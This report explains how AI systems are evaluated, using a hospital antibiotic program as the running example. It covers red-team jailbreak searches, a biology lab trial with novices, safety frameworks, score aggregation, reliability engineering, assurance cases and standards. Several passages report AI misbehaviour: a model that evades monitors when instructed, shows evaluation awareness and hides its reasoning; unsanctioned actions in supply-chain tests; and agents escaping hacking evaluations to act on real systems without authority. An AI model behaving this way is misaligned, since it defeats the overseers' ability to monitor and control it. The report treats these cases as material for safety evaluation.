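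Evaluators can also measure how much effort it takes to break a system. AISI timed its red teams as they looked for a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time needed rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. That may be long enough to deter a casual user, but not a well-funded group, and AISI still found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

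The success rate also depends on what the grader counts. A strict grader might count only replies that would meaningfully help someone cause harm, while a lenient one counts any reply that isn't a refusal, including confident but nonsensical ones. Grading errors matter more when successes are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks truly succeed, and the grader catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the 980 failures. It would report about 38 successes, nearly twice the true number.

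A single confirmed success proves that a safeguard can fail, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that it can't. If a red team makes 3,000 independent attempts without success, the rule of three puts the success rate for attempts of that kind below 0.1% with 95% confidence. It gives no limit for approaches the team didn't think of, which real attackers could look for. The defended Go programs, for example, stopped the known attacks but lost to new ones. A failed search is more persuasive when the team was skilled, had plenty of time, knew how the safeguards worked, and could find weaknesses planted to test it.

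### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Whether a capable model helps people cause harm depends on the people as well as the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that addressed the concern that language models might help beginners build a virus from its genetic sequence.

In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had internet access but no language models. Both groups worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour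 sessions over eight weeks.

Participants had five tasks: pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The preregistered main outcome was success at all three middle tasks. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups' work together, so the staff who assessed it didn't know who had used a language model.

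| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but the group with access to them got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. In a post hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

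The trial had less statistical power than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but hardly anyone succeeded. They estimate that the trial therefore had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is reasonable evidence against a very large benefit, but it does little to rule out a modest one.

The study helps explain why good benchmark scores didn't lead to success in the lab. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners couldn't recognise the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture.

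The findings apply to novices using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using these findings to estimate the worst case, since newer models, better tools or more skilled users could change the result. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it split the work into separate tasks.

This design and AISI's simulation have nearly opposite strengths. The trial measured what real people achieved with real equipment, and random assignment allows a causal conclusion about the models' effect. But it took eight weeks and produced only nine successes on its main outcome, and developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026. AISI could run its simulation hundreds of times, change one sentence of the instructions and repeat it with each new model, but it can't be sure that the models would behave the same way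 outside the simulation. A developer that needs an answer before release will usually have to rely on faster tests like AISI's, and can use occasional trials to check how well they predict real effects.

Incident reports are the other source of evidence about harm in use. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page, for example, lists the unsanctioned actions in AISI's July tests. Such records prove that a kind of failure can happen and may reveal one nobody thought to test for. They can't provide a failure rate, because they don't count uses without incident and some incidents go unreported. The hospital can better estimate the rate by logging every order the model prepares and recording which ones go wrong.

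### Thresholds and safety cases

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that connect test results to decisions. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists four usual parts: the developer identifies how its models could cause a catastrophe, tests for the capabilities involved, specifies safeguards for each level of capability, and sets up oversight to make sure it keeps to the plan. No common standard defines an acceptable level of risk, so each developer chooses its own.

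OpenAI's framework places a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. After further tests, it concluded that Astra did. Tightening controls at the "cannot rule out" stage is sensible, since a model that hasn't yet shown a capability may only lack the right tools or enough time.

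Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to make a different argument for its safety. Before then, the safety case, which is the AI counterpart of an assurance case, can rest on the model being too weak to do serious damage. AISI published a template for this argument in 2024. Astra is now capable of serious damage, so OpenAI has to show that its safeguards stop malicious users and that the model won't take harmful action on its own.

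For the second claim, OpenAI relies mainly on Astra's alignment, supplemented by automated monitoring of its reasoning and actions. OpenAI reports weaknesses in both. Astra's frequent evaluation awareness makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring, and its less revealing chain of thought makes the monitor less likely to catch what the tests missed. Astra could also sometimes evade the monitors when instructed to. OpenAI considers release justified because Astra broke fewer rules overall than Sol in its evaluations. AISI's supply-chain test is the clearest evidence against relying on that comparison, and OpenAI deserves credit for including AISI's early findings in the system card.

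Outside critics doubt that developers should rely so heavily on any test before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before using an earlier model widely within the company. The most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The institute accepts that such reviews are necessary but argues that control should depend more on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

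The hospital can't repeat most of these tests, and a developer's system card doesn't cover the hospital's own prescribing software. But the hospital can rely much less on the model's behaviour to prevent orders that no doctor has approved. If the software accepts an order only with a doctor's signature, and the model has no access to the signing keys or to the program that checks signatures, engineers can test that barrier directly. They would still have to find out whether busy doctors sign the model's orders without checking them.

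## Frameworks that span several paradigms

The hospital has different kinds of evidence about its four programs: a solver's check of the rule base, measured error rates for the classifier and the hybrid, and specialists' grades for repeated runs of the language model. It has to combine this evidence to compare the programs or decide whether any of them is good enough. Three frameworks offer ways to do so. Each keeps part of the assessment the same for every kind of AI and leaves the evaluator to supply the rest.

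| Framework | What stays the same | What the evaluator supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute tree | A hierarchy of attributes, a scale from 0 to 1 and a rule for combining scores | A metric for each attribute, its conversion to the scale, and the weights |
| Reliability engineering | A definition of failure, a stated range of conditions, and a record of failures and repairs | The ways this system can fail, the stresses to test and the unit of use |
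| Assurance case | A structure of claims, arguments and evidence | The claims about this system and the tests or proofs behind them |

### A tree of attributes

Mattioli and colleagues proposed the first framework for the Confiance.ai programme. They accept that nobody can measure trustworthiness in the strict sense, because no reference quantity exists to compare it with. Instead, they break it into parts and score those, in four steps:

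1. Build a tree with trustworthiness at the root. The main branches are technology (such as accuracy, robustness and safety), interaction (such as usability), ethics (such as fairness and privacy) and outside checks such as certification.
2. Choose a metric or another method of evaluation for each leaf.
3. Convert every result to a scale on which 0 means that the property is absent and 1 means that the system has it fully.
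4. Combine the scores, branch by branch, into an overall one.

The tree also has to suit the application. *AITA*, Braunschweig, Buijsman and colleagues' preface to a symposium on the subject (2024), notes that the relevant attributes and their target values depend on how critical the system is, who uses it and for what.

Mattioli and colleagues want the assessment to fit the paradigm as well, but they work out only the data-driven case. One of their metrics, data completeness, is the share of values that are not missing. If the hospital has 1,000 patients with 40 fields each, and one allergic patient's allergy field is empty, completeness is 39,999/40,000, or 99.998%, even though the missing value could kill that patient. Other leaves have no accepted metric. For example, the framework requires a number for explainability, but they report that researchers have no unified scale for it.

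For symbolic AI, the paper says only that the attributes also apply to the quality of the knowledge and reasoning. An evaluator could also score the rule base for completeness, for example by the share of possible patients for whom it reaches a recommendation. If the classifier and the rule base both scored 0.95, the tree would show the same completeness score for the classifier's missing data and the rule base's missing rules, although these faults need different repairs.

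Later work has developed the method more than it has applied it to other kinds of AI. *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez et al., 2024) proposes a new way to combine scores, again with machine learning as the example. The programme's first engineering guidebook, described in IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems* (2025), focuses on deep learning. In June 2026 the same institute announced a 48-month project to extend the method to generative and hybrid AI. The partners will test the method on about ten applications, including a chatbot that answers questions about past flights (*Industrial and responsible AI*, 2026). The announcement contains no results, and the project will run until about mid-2030.

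### How the combining rule picks the winner

The 2023 paper left the fourth step as "work in progress", but the choice of rule can decide which system wins. Suppose the hospital has scored two programs on robustness and safety:

| Program | Robustness | Safety | Total with equal weights | Total with a Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

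Equal weights favour A, because its robustness makes up for its poor safety. Mattioli and colleagues object that a weighted sum treats the attributes as independent, and they recommend rules such as the Choquet integral, which also gives weights to combinations of attributes. The evaluator sorts the scores from the lowest, a₁, to the highest, aₙ, sets a₀ to 0, and calculates

C = Σ (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) × μ(attributes i to n)

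where μ is the weight of a group of attributes and the full set has a weight of 1. Here the hospital gives robustness alone a weight of 0.2 and safety alone 0.3. Both of A's scores reach 0.3, so that much counts in full. Only robustness continues to 0.9, so the other 0.6 counts at a weight of 0.2, and the total is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.42. B gets 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.53.

The two single weights add up to only 0.5, so the hospital values the attributes more together than apart. Sebag (2022) calls this synergy in the slides *NN-based Hierarchical Choquet Integrals*. The opposite is redundancy, where two attributes largely overlap, as a home's central location and its access to public transport may.

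A weighted sum could also have preferred B, if the hospital had given safety more than 57% of the weight. But it can't reward balance in general. Suppose there were also a program C, with the reverse of A's scores (0.3 and 0.9), and a program D, with 0.55 on both. Whatever the weights, either A or C would get at least 0.60, so D would never come first. The Choquet integral above ranks D above both, with 0.55 for D, 0.48 for C and 0.42 for A.

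The conversion to a common scale matters as much as the combining rule. Suppose the safety scores come from the number of dangerous recommendations per 1,000 patients, where none scores 1 and ten scores 0. Program A makes seven and gets 0.3, while B makes four and gets 0.6. If the hospital moves the zero point from 10 to 20, their safety scores rise to 0.65 and 0.80. With the same Choquet weights, A now ranks above B, by 0.70 to 0.59, although neither program has changed. Mattioli and colleagues recommend MACBETH, which builds such scales from people's judgements of how much better one result is than another. This makes the choice explicit, but another group of people could still choose a different scale.

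Choosing the weights also takes more work as the tree grows. With *n* attributes, a full Choquet integral needs 2ⁿ − 2 weights, which is 2 for two attributes and 1,022 for ten. Combining scores in stages, as in Sebag's hierarchical version, reduces the number. Splitting the ten attributes into two groups of five requires 30 weights for each group and 2 more to combine the groups, or 62 in all.

### Safety and minimum thresholds

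Many safety engineers would object to both totals, because no amount of robustness helps a patient who receives a dangerous drug. With the Choquet integral, robustness compensates less for poor safety, but a large enough gain in robustness would still offset a small loss in safety. If A's robustness rose by 0.1, its total would rise by 0.02, whereas a fall of 0.1 in its safety would lower the total by 0.08. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of AI agents, keeps eight components of confidence separate so that a weak one stays visible.

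A defender of totals can reply that minimum thresholds solve the problem. If the hospital requires a safety score of at least 0.5 before it calculates a total, program A is excluded, however robust it is. The total then ranks only programs that are safe enough, and trading one attribute against another is much easier to defend.

This reply works if the hospital sets a threshold for each serious hazard. A program that scores 0.2 for allergic reactions and 0.9 for kidney damage averages 0.55, so it would pass a threshold of 0.5 on the average despite its low score for allergic reactions. The thresholds should also apply to the lower end of each confidence interval, since the true score may be below 0.5 when the measured score is 0.52 with a margin of 0.05. Even then, programs that score just above and just below a threshold are almost equally safe.

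Researchers still disagree about whether to combine results into a single score. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) defends doing so because users may find a long list of results too complex to act on. It derives a score for language models from the characteristics that users value, and reports that this works better than averaging. Such a score can reflect users' priorities well, but users may not know which failures are dangerous. Work linked to Confiance.ai has moved partly away from single scores. In *Introducing RUM*, Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini (2025) announce a framework for AI components in which many of the new metrics are "of non-aggregative nature".

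### Failure modes and operating envelopes

Reliability engineers measure how often a system fails in use and assess whether repairs are helping. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt the field's methods to AI. They require every reliability claim to come with a definition of failure, documented evidence and an operating envelope, which states the intended users, inputs, tools and conditions. When developers change a prompt, model or tool, they have to retest whatever the change affects, because the old evidence may no longer apply.

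The engineers then carry out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the ways the system could fail and record each one's likely causes, the signs that would reveal it and the controls that would limit the damage. Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels: a technical component, the loop in which an agent acts and checks its work, the agent's conduct, and the surrounding network or governance. One incident can involve all four. For example, when agents broke out of hacking evaluations in 2026, they found a route to the internet, kept going past the intended boundary, acted on real systems without authority, and exposed weak oversight of the test.

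The same headings can cover all four versions of the antibiotic program, but most of the entries differ:

| Version | A likely failure mode | A test that provokes it | A repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule base | No rule covers an unusual patient | Cases from outside the rules' intended scope | Add a rule or a referral |
| Classifier | A new ward has different patients | A sample with many kidney patients | Retrain on the new ward's records |
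| Classifier with rule checks | A check passes because the allergy field is empty | Records that mention the allergy only in the notes | Refuse to recommend until someone fills in the field |
| Language model | The drug changes with the wording of the notes | Repeated runs on reworded notes | Change the instructions or the model |

For generative AI, Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the system's stated reasoning is unsound, and a justified refusal to answer as a success. The first rule would catch a system that recommends the right drug for the wrong reason, but only if its stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

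### Accelerated tests

Random testing seldom reaches the most dangerous conditions, so engineers concentrate their tests on them. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to do this for AI systems: running many more tasks than usual, feeding the system corrupted or hostile inputs, and making its surroundings harsher, for instance with bad weather or failing tools.

It is difficult to convert a failure rate measured under stress into a rate for ordinary use. A manufacturer can run lamps hot and use a known relation between temperature and wear to predict how long they will last at normal temperatures. AI has no comparable general law, so evaluators need to know how often each stressful condition occurs. The hospital can test the classifier on a few hundred allergic patients whose allergy field is empty, then multiply the failure rate by the proportion of such patients. It can't do this for deliberate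 attacks, because nobody knows how often attackers will try.

Accelerated tests can also show how errors spread. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which Fenglian Pan and other researchers injected errors into three parts of a simulated car's perception system. Their model gives each part a baseline error rate and adds the errors that the other parts' earlier errors trigger:

error rate of part m = its own baseline + Σ errors triggered by the other parts

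This model outperformed models that treated the parts as independent. The same idea suits a hybrid in which a network's errors cause errors in the reasoner. The results don't give failure rates for cars on the road, because they came from a simulator in which the researchers knew every injected error.

### Field data from self-driving cars

Pan and colleagues' best example with real data concerns cars that companies tested on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. A failure here is a disengagement, in which the car leaves autonomous mode. Miles driven measure exposure, or how much the companies used the cars. For each company, the model is

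expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

so a negative β means that the rate per mile is falling.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | β | Standard error | Change per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +0.8% |

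Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, about a seventh of Zoox's. Ranking the companies by disengagement counts alone would have produced a very different order.

The basic model assumes that monthly counts vary only as much as independent random events would. Waymo's varied about twice as much, so Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error of its β by √2.03, from 0.011 to 0.016. The resulting 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.01, so Waymo's apparent improvement could be due to chance. The improvement is clearer for Cruise and Pony AI.

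Fewer disengagements don't necessarily mean safer cars. The count omits dangerous moments when nobody took over, and a company could improve its rate by choosing easier routes. Pan and colleagues therefore keep disengagements separate from collisions. The figures are also too old to describe today's cars.

The hospital could analyse its programs in the same way, counting recommendations instead of miles and treating a doctor's override as a failure. Reliability engineers log each failure, find the cause, make a repair and compare the rates before and after. Suppose the hospital records 12 overrides in 4,000 recommendations, retrains the classifier, and then records 6 in the next 4,000. The rate has halved, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time even if retraining had no effect. If the 6 overrides had come from only 2,000 recommendations, the rate would not have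 changed.

There are almost no long-running field logs that link AI agents' failures to exposure, software versions and tools. Pan and colleagues found controlled tests and collections of incidents, but no such logs.

### Conventional, generative and agentic AI

A comparison by Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, suggests where to look for failures in each kind of system. They divide an AI system into 11 layers, from hardware and power up to the reasoning of agents, and rate how prominent reliability concerns are at each layer on a scale from 1 to 5. These are six of the layers:

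| Layer | Conventional AI | Generative AI | Agentic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Models | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Data | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Learning after deployment | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent reasoning and coordination | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The ratings describe how much attention each layer has received, not how often it fails. A low rating may mean that a problem has been neglected. Lin and Zhang warn that faults in any layer can spread. In one of their examples, a badly calibrated vibration sensor on a train leads a model to predict defects that don't exist, which causes needless rescheduling and delays. Faults can also spread downwards, as when trading agents in an energy market make decisions that destabilise the power grid.

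"Conventional AI" here means machine learning for tasks such as classification and control, so the comparison doesn't treat rule-based systems as a separate class. An evaluator could use most of the layers for the hospital's rule base, but would have to replace the data layer with a knowledge layer.

Lin and Zhang also propose scoring an organisation's awareness of these problems. Staff mark which of about 47 areas of reliability research they know, and each marked area earns a point. The score could reveal gaps in training, but it doesn't measure reliability, because staff could know every method without using any.

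### AMLAS, stage by stage

Assurance cases start from the claim that an evaluator wants to support. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), combines a development process with reusable patterns for the argument. At each of six stages, engineers collect evidence and use it to complete that stage's part of the safety case. For the hospital's classifier, the stages might look like this:

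1. **Scope.** The hospital describes the ward, the whole prescribing system and the classifier's role in it. It decides how much of the overall safety target the classifier must meet.
2. **Requirements.** Engineers turn this into something they can test, such as "recommend penicillins to at most 2% of severely allergic patients".
3. **Data.** They specify what the training and test records must contain, and justify it.
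4. **Learning.** Developers train the classifier, log their decisions and run their own tests.
5. **Verification.** Evaluators check the finished classifier against the requirements, using data kept for that purpose.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install it in the prescribing system, test realistic situations and record any erroneous behaviour.

A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the classifier fails verification for kidney patients, for example, the hospital may need to collect more of their records.

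The third stage covers four properties of the data. Data are relevant if the records match the ward, accurate if the labels are right, balanced if each type of patient appears often enough, and complete if the records cover the whole range of conditions. Completeness therefore means something different here than in the Confiance.ai metric. A file with no empty fields would still be incomplete in this sense if it contained no kidney patients.

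*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows how much work a full case involves. It applies AMLAS to a component that detects pedestrians for an emergency braking system, which requires 34 separate items of evidence. Even a complete set doesn't prove that the braking system is safe, because AMLAS assumes that the system's overall safety requirements are correct, and engineers have to justify those elsewhere in the safety case. For example, if a hospital's hazard analysis left out drug interactions, a classifier that recommends drugs could pass all six AMLAS stages and still recommend a dangerous combination.

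The process was designed for supervised learning, which is evident in its middle stages, data and learning. The scope, requirements and deployment stages would need little change for the rule base. But the hospital would have to replace the data stage with a review of where the specialists' knowledge came from, and the learning stage with an account of how they wrote and revised the rules. It could use a solver at the verification stage. The hospital can't document the language model's training data, so it would depend on the developer for evidence about both the data and learning stages.

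### Reinforcement learning in AMLAS

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Their version, AMLAS-RL, keeps the six stages and leaves the first unchanged. The second changes because a single action may be neither safe nor unsafe by itself, so engineers have to write requirements for whole sequences of actions. These requirements are often the same as those for the whole system.

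The biggest change is in the third stage. A learned policy has no fixed set of cases, so the team writes separate plans for training, the developers' own tests, and verification by an independent team. The four questions about data now apply to the simulator, which has to reproduce real movement accurately, cover the operating conditions and supply the readings the real sensors would, while the training plan has to make the policy explore enough situations.

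Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. They require a success rate of at least 60%, at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and a limited number of collisions with an obstacle. They mark the two limits as conflicting with the main goal because the quickest route may lead through a hazard. Developers then know to treat these limits separately in the reward.

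The example also shows how easily an imprecisely worded requirement can lead an evaluator to verify the wrong property. In the hazard analysis, the risk became substantial after about 20 time steps in unsafe zones *in total*, but the requirement is only that the vehicle will not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20. A vehicle that spends 15 time steps in each of three zones could meet that requirement, although its total is 45. The collision requirement is that the vehicle will not collide "with probability of 0.1", which presumably means a collision risk of at most 10%. If so, 29 independent missions without a collision would be enough to support it with 95% confidence. Read literally, however, it would allow the vehicle to crash on 90% of its missions.

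### The BIG argument and whole systems

An AMLAS case covers one component, but a patient's safety also depends on the nurses who fill in the record and the doctors who sign the order. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins and others, several of whom also wrote AMLAS, addresses the whole system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, combines technical and social evidence, and builds on established safety practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced models, cites the BIG argument.

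A case of this kind for the hospital would include the classifier's AMLAS argument as one branch. Other branches would have to show that doctors notice bad recommendations, that referrals reach someone at night, and that the program doesn't serve one group of patients much worse than another. If the hospital replaced the classifier with the language model, it could keep the top claim and most of these branches, but it would need new evidence for them because doctors may respond differently to advice in prose.

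The kind of argument inside a branch can also change with the paradigm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds, including comparative arguments, risk-based arguments and demonstrative arguments, which rely on deduction. A solver's certificate can support a demonstrative argument about the rule base, and Guaranteed Safe AI would extend this approach to more capable systems. The classifier's error rates fit a risk-based argument. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra was partly comparative, since it relied on Astra breaking fewer rules than Sol. A system can be safer than its predecessor and still be too dangerous to use, so a comparative argument depends on the baseline being acceptably safe.

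Unlike the attribute tree, an assurance case can therefore include every kind of evidence in this example without converting it to a number. But it doesn't rank the programs, and people have to judge whether each argument is convincing. A team that wants to release a product may look harder for evidence that supports its claim than for evidence against it, so someone outside the team should try to refute the case.

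### Evidence of fewer failures

The publications behind these frameworks explain how to use them but offer little evidence that systems assessed with them fail less often. Mattioli and colleagues illustrate their metrics but don't test whether a higher total predicts fewer failures. The self-driving data show that rates fell at two companies, but not that reliability engineering caused the fall. Pan and colleagues describe the controls they recommend for agents as sound practice, but say that nobody has yet measured how those controls affect failures in the field. Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on one simulated vehicle.

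A system that scores well on a trustworthiness framework may not help people do better work. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023) tested a scorecard with nine criteria by giving people one of two versions of a report-writing tool, one designed to score well and the other to score badly. Users of the first version rated it higher on six of the nine criteria and found it more credible and less risky. However, their reports were not significantly better, and scored slightly lower on average than the other group's.

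Researchers could test the three frameworks more directly by planting the same faults, such as a reversed inequality, a drug missing from the list of penicillins and a test set without kidney patients, in several copies of the antibiotic program. They could then randomly assign teams to use one of the frameworks or their usual methods, and count the faults each team found before release. The teams would need equal time and budgets. Otherwise, users of a framework that requires 34 items of evidence might find more faults only because they spent longer looking.

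## What standards and regulators cover

The hospital can choose any of these frameworks unless a law or regulator requires a particular kind of evidence. Most international AI standards come from a joint committee of ISO and IEC, and they are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The EU's AI Act is binding across most sectors, while US federal guidance on AI risk is voluntary. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has considered each kind of AI separately. Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are jointly writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

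| Instrument | Kinds of AI covered | Evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Neural networks | Statistical tests, proofs, field trials | Parts 1 and 2 published |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | All AI (Part 2); text generators (Part 8) | Software tests chosen by risk; red teaming | Part 2 published; Part 8 in draft |
| TS 22440 series | AI in safety functions | Not settled | In development |
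| EASA rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Tests, data controls and monitoring | Proposed in November 2025 |
| EASA (2026), Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, among others | Varies with the kind of AI | Consultation closed; not binding |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning | A documented development and assurance process | Draft |
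| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Systems that infer outputs, by learning or from encoded knowledge | Declared accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models that can do many tasks, including large language models | Documentation; adversarial tests for the most capable | In application since August 2025 |
| US AI Risk Management Framework | All AI | Measures chosen by the organisation | Voluntary; under revision |
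| US Generative AI Profile | Generative AI | Suggested actions for 12 risks | Voluntary; published in 2024 |

### ISO/IEC standards

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, and its 2021 overview describes three groups of methods. Statistical methods measure performance on a stated dataset, so another team can reproduce the result. Formal methods prove a property over a whole range of inputs. Empirical methods, such as field trials, depend partly on expert judgement, so a second team may reach a different conclusion. Evaluators usually need a combination, because each method captures only some aspects of robustness.

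The overview gives background rather than requirements. Part 2 explains how to select and apply formal methods, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* lists it for adoption in Europe. In late 2024, the standards database Genorma listed a third part, on statistical methods, as a new project.

In May 2024, ISO/IEC received a proposal for a fifth part, on whether the methodology also applies to "other artificial intelligence algorithms". The title does not specify whether these include written rules or only other types of machine learning. The proposal was still at the first stage in December 2024.

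Much of the 2021 workflow would suit a rule base. An evaluator states the robustness goals, plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, decides whether the system met the goals, and returns to an earlier step if it did not. The measurements are harder to apply to a rule base. One formal method looks for the "maximum stable space", the largest region around an input in which the output stays the same. Suppose a rule withholds a drug when a patient's kidney function is below 30, and one patient's value is 31. The stable region extends only one unit downwards, even if 30 is the right threshold. In a neural network, a region this small might mean that the answer changes arbitrarily. The evaluator of a rule base can read the threshold, and needs to check whether it is medically sound and whether the laboratory can measure kidney function that precisely.

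The ISO/IEC 42119 series has a broader scope. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), applies an existing family of software-testing standards to AI and uses the system's risks to select the tests. This approach suits a rule base well, since ordinary software testing already compares a program with a specification. Part 3 covers verification and validation, including formal methods, and Part 7 covers red teaming. ISO/IEC is also drafting Part 8, on systems that answer text prompts with generated text. It will build on Part 7 and cover how to analyse, interpret and document the results.

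Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs, as an airbag controller must. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can assess the first class with existing functional-safety standards. The second needs additional methods, and the third has no known adequate methods. A technology's class depends on whether suitable methods exist rather than on the AI paradigm, so a small, fully verified neural network could be in an easier class than a large rule base that nobody can check. The report's successor, the TS 22440 series, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal.

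According to the same sheet, the committee had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more. Several of the major ones it names concern machine learning or generative AI, and a draft on performance measurement covers clustering as well as classification. None of the titles mentions rule-based systems, reinforcement learning or hybrids, but the list is selective, so such projects may still exist. The committee is also still updating its vocabulary to cover generative AI, and ISO/IEC's draft amendment on the subject is forecast to be published in March 2027.

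### Aviation: machine learning first

Aviation engineers traditionally show that software is safe by tracing its code back to requirements. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that this is difficult for learned systems because their performance depends heavily on data, and engineers may be unable to specify all of their behaviour by breaking requirements down into smaller ones.

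EASA therefore began with machine learning. Issue 02 of *EASA Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* was published in March 2024. At Level 1, AI assists a person, and at Level 2 it can act under human oversight. Level 3 covers automation with little or no human intervention during operation. All four versions of the antibiotic program are at Level 1 as long as a doctor makes every decision. The levels describe how people and the system divide the work, so they don't depend on the paradigm.

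EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets the terms for the rulemaking and takes Issue 02 as its basis. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the resulting proposal, NPA 2025-07, includes supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA will later extend the framework to reinforcement learning and to knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems. EASA also planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

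EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, the set of conditions it is meant for. Applicants have to link their tests to the aircraft's safety assessment, cover abnormal and edge cases as well as normal ones, and monitor performance after deployment. For machine learning, they also have to justify how they selected and labelled the data, and show that the data are representative.

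How much evidence a system needs depends on the risk and on how far people rely on it. EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need qualification, a formal check of its suitability, if an independent check fully verifies its outputs. A planning program could therefore need less scrutiny if a trustworthy checker tests every answer than if engineers accept its answers directly. This principle applies to any AI paradigm, but a written medical recommendation can rarely be fully verified.

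In June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. An EASA slide hosted by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, also includes hybrid AI in the technology that needs guidance. An unsigned blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises the opening chapters of Issue 03 and adds that large language models are in scope, with strict limits on how critical their use may be.

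According to the post, the main evidence depends on the type of AI. Assessors of a learned model examine whether its training data are correct, complete and representative, and whether it copes with new situations. For a knowledge-based system, they examine the knowledge base instead. EASA also distinguishes knowledge-based AI, in which an engine draws its own inferences, from traditional software, in which every rule is written into the code. The hospital's 300 rules would probably count as AI if an inference engine applied them, but could count as ordinary software if programmers wrote them as fixed if-then statements, although a false rule would harm the patient in both cases.

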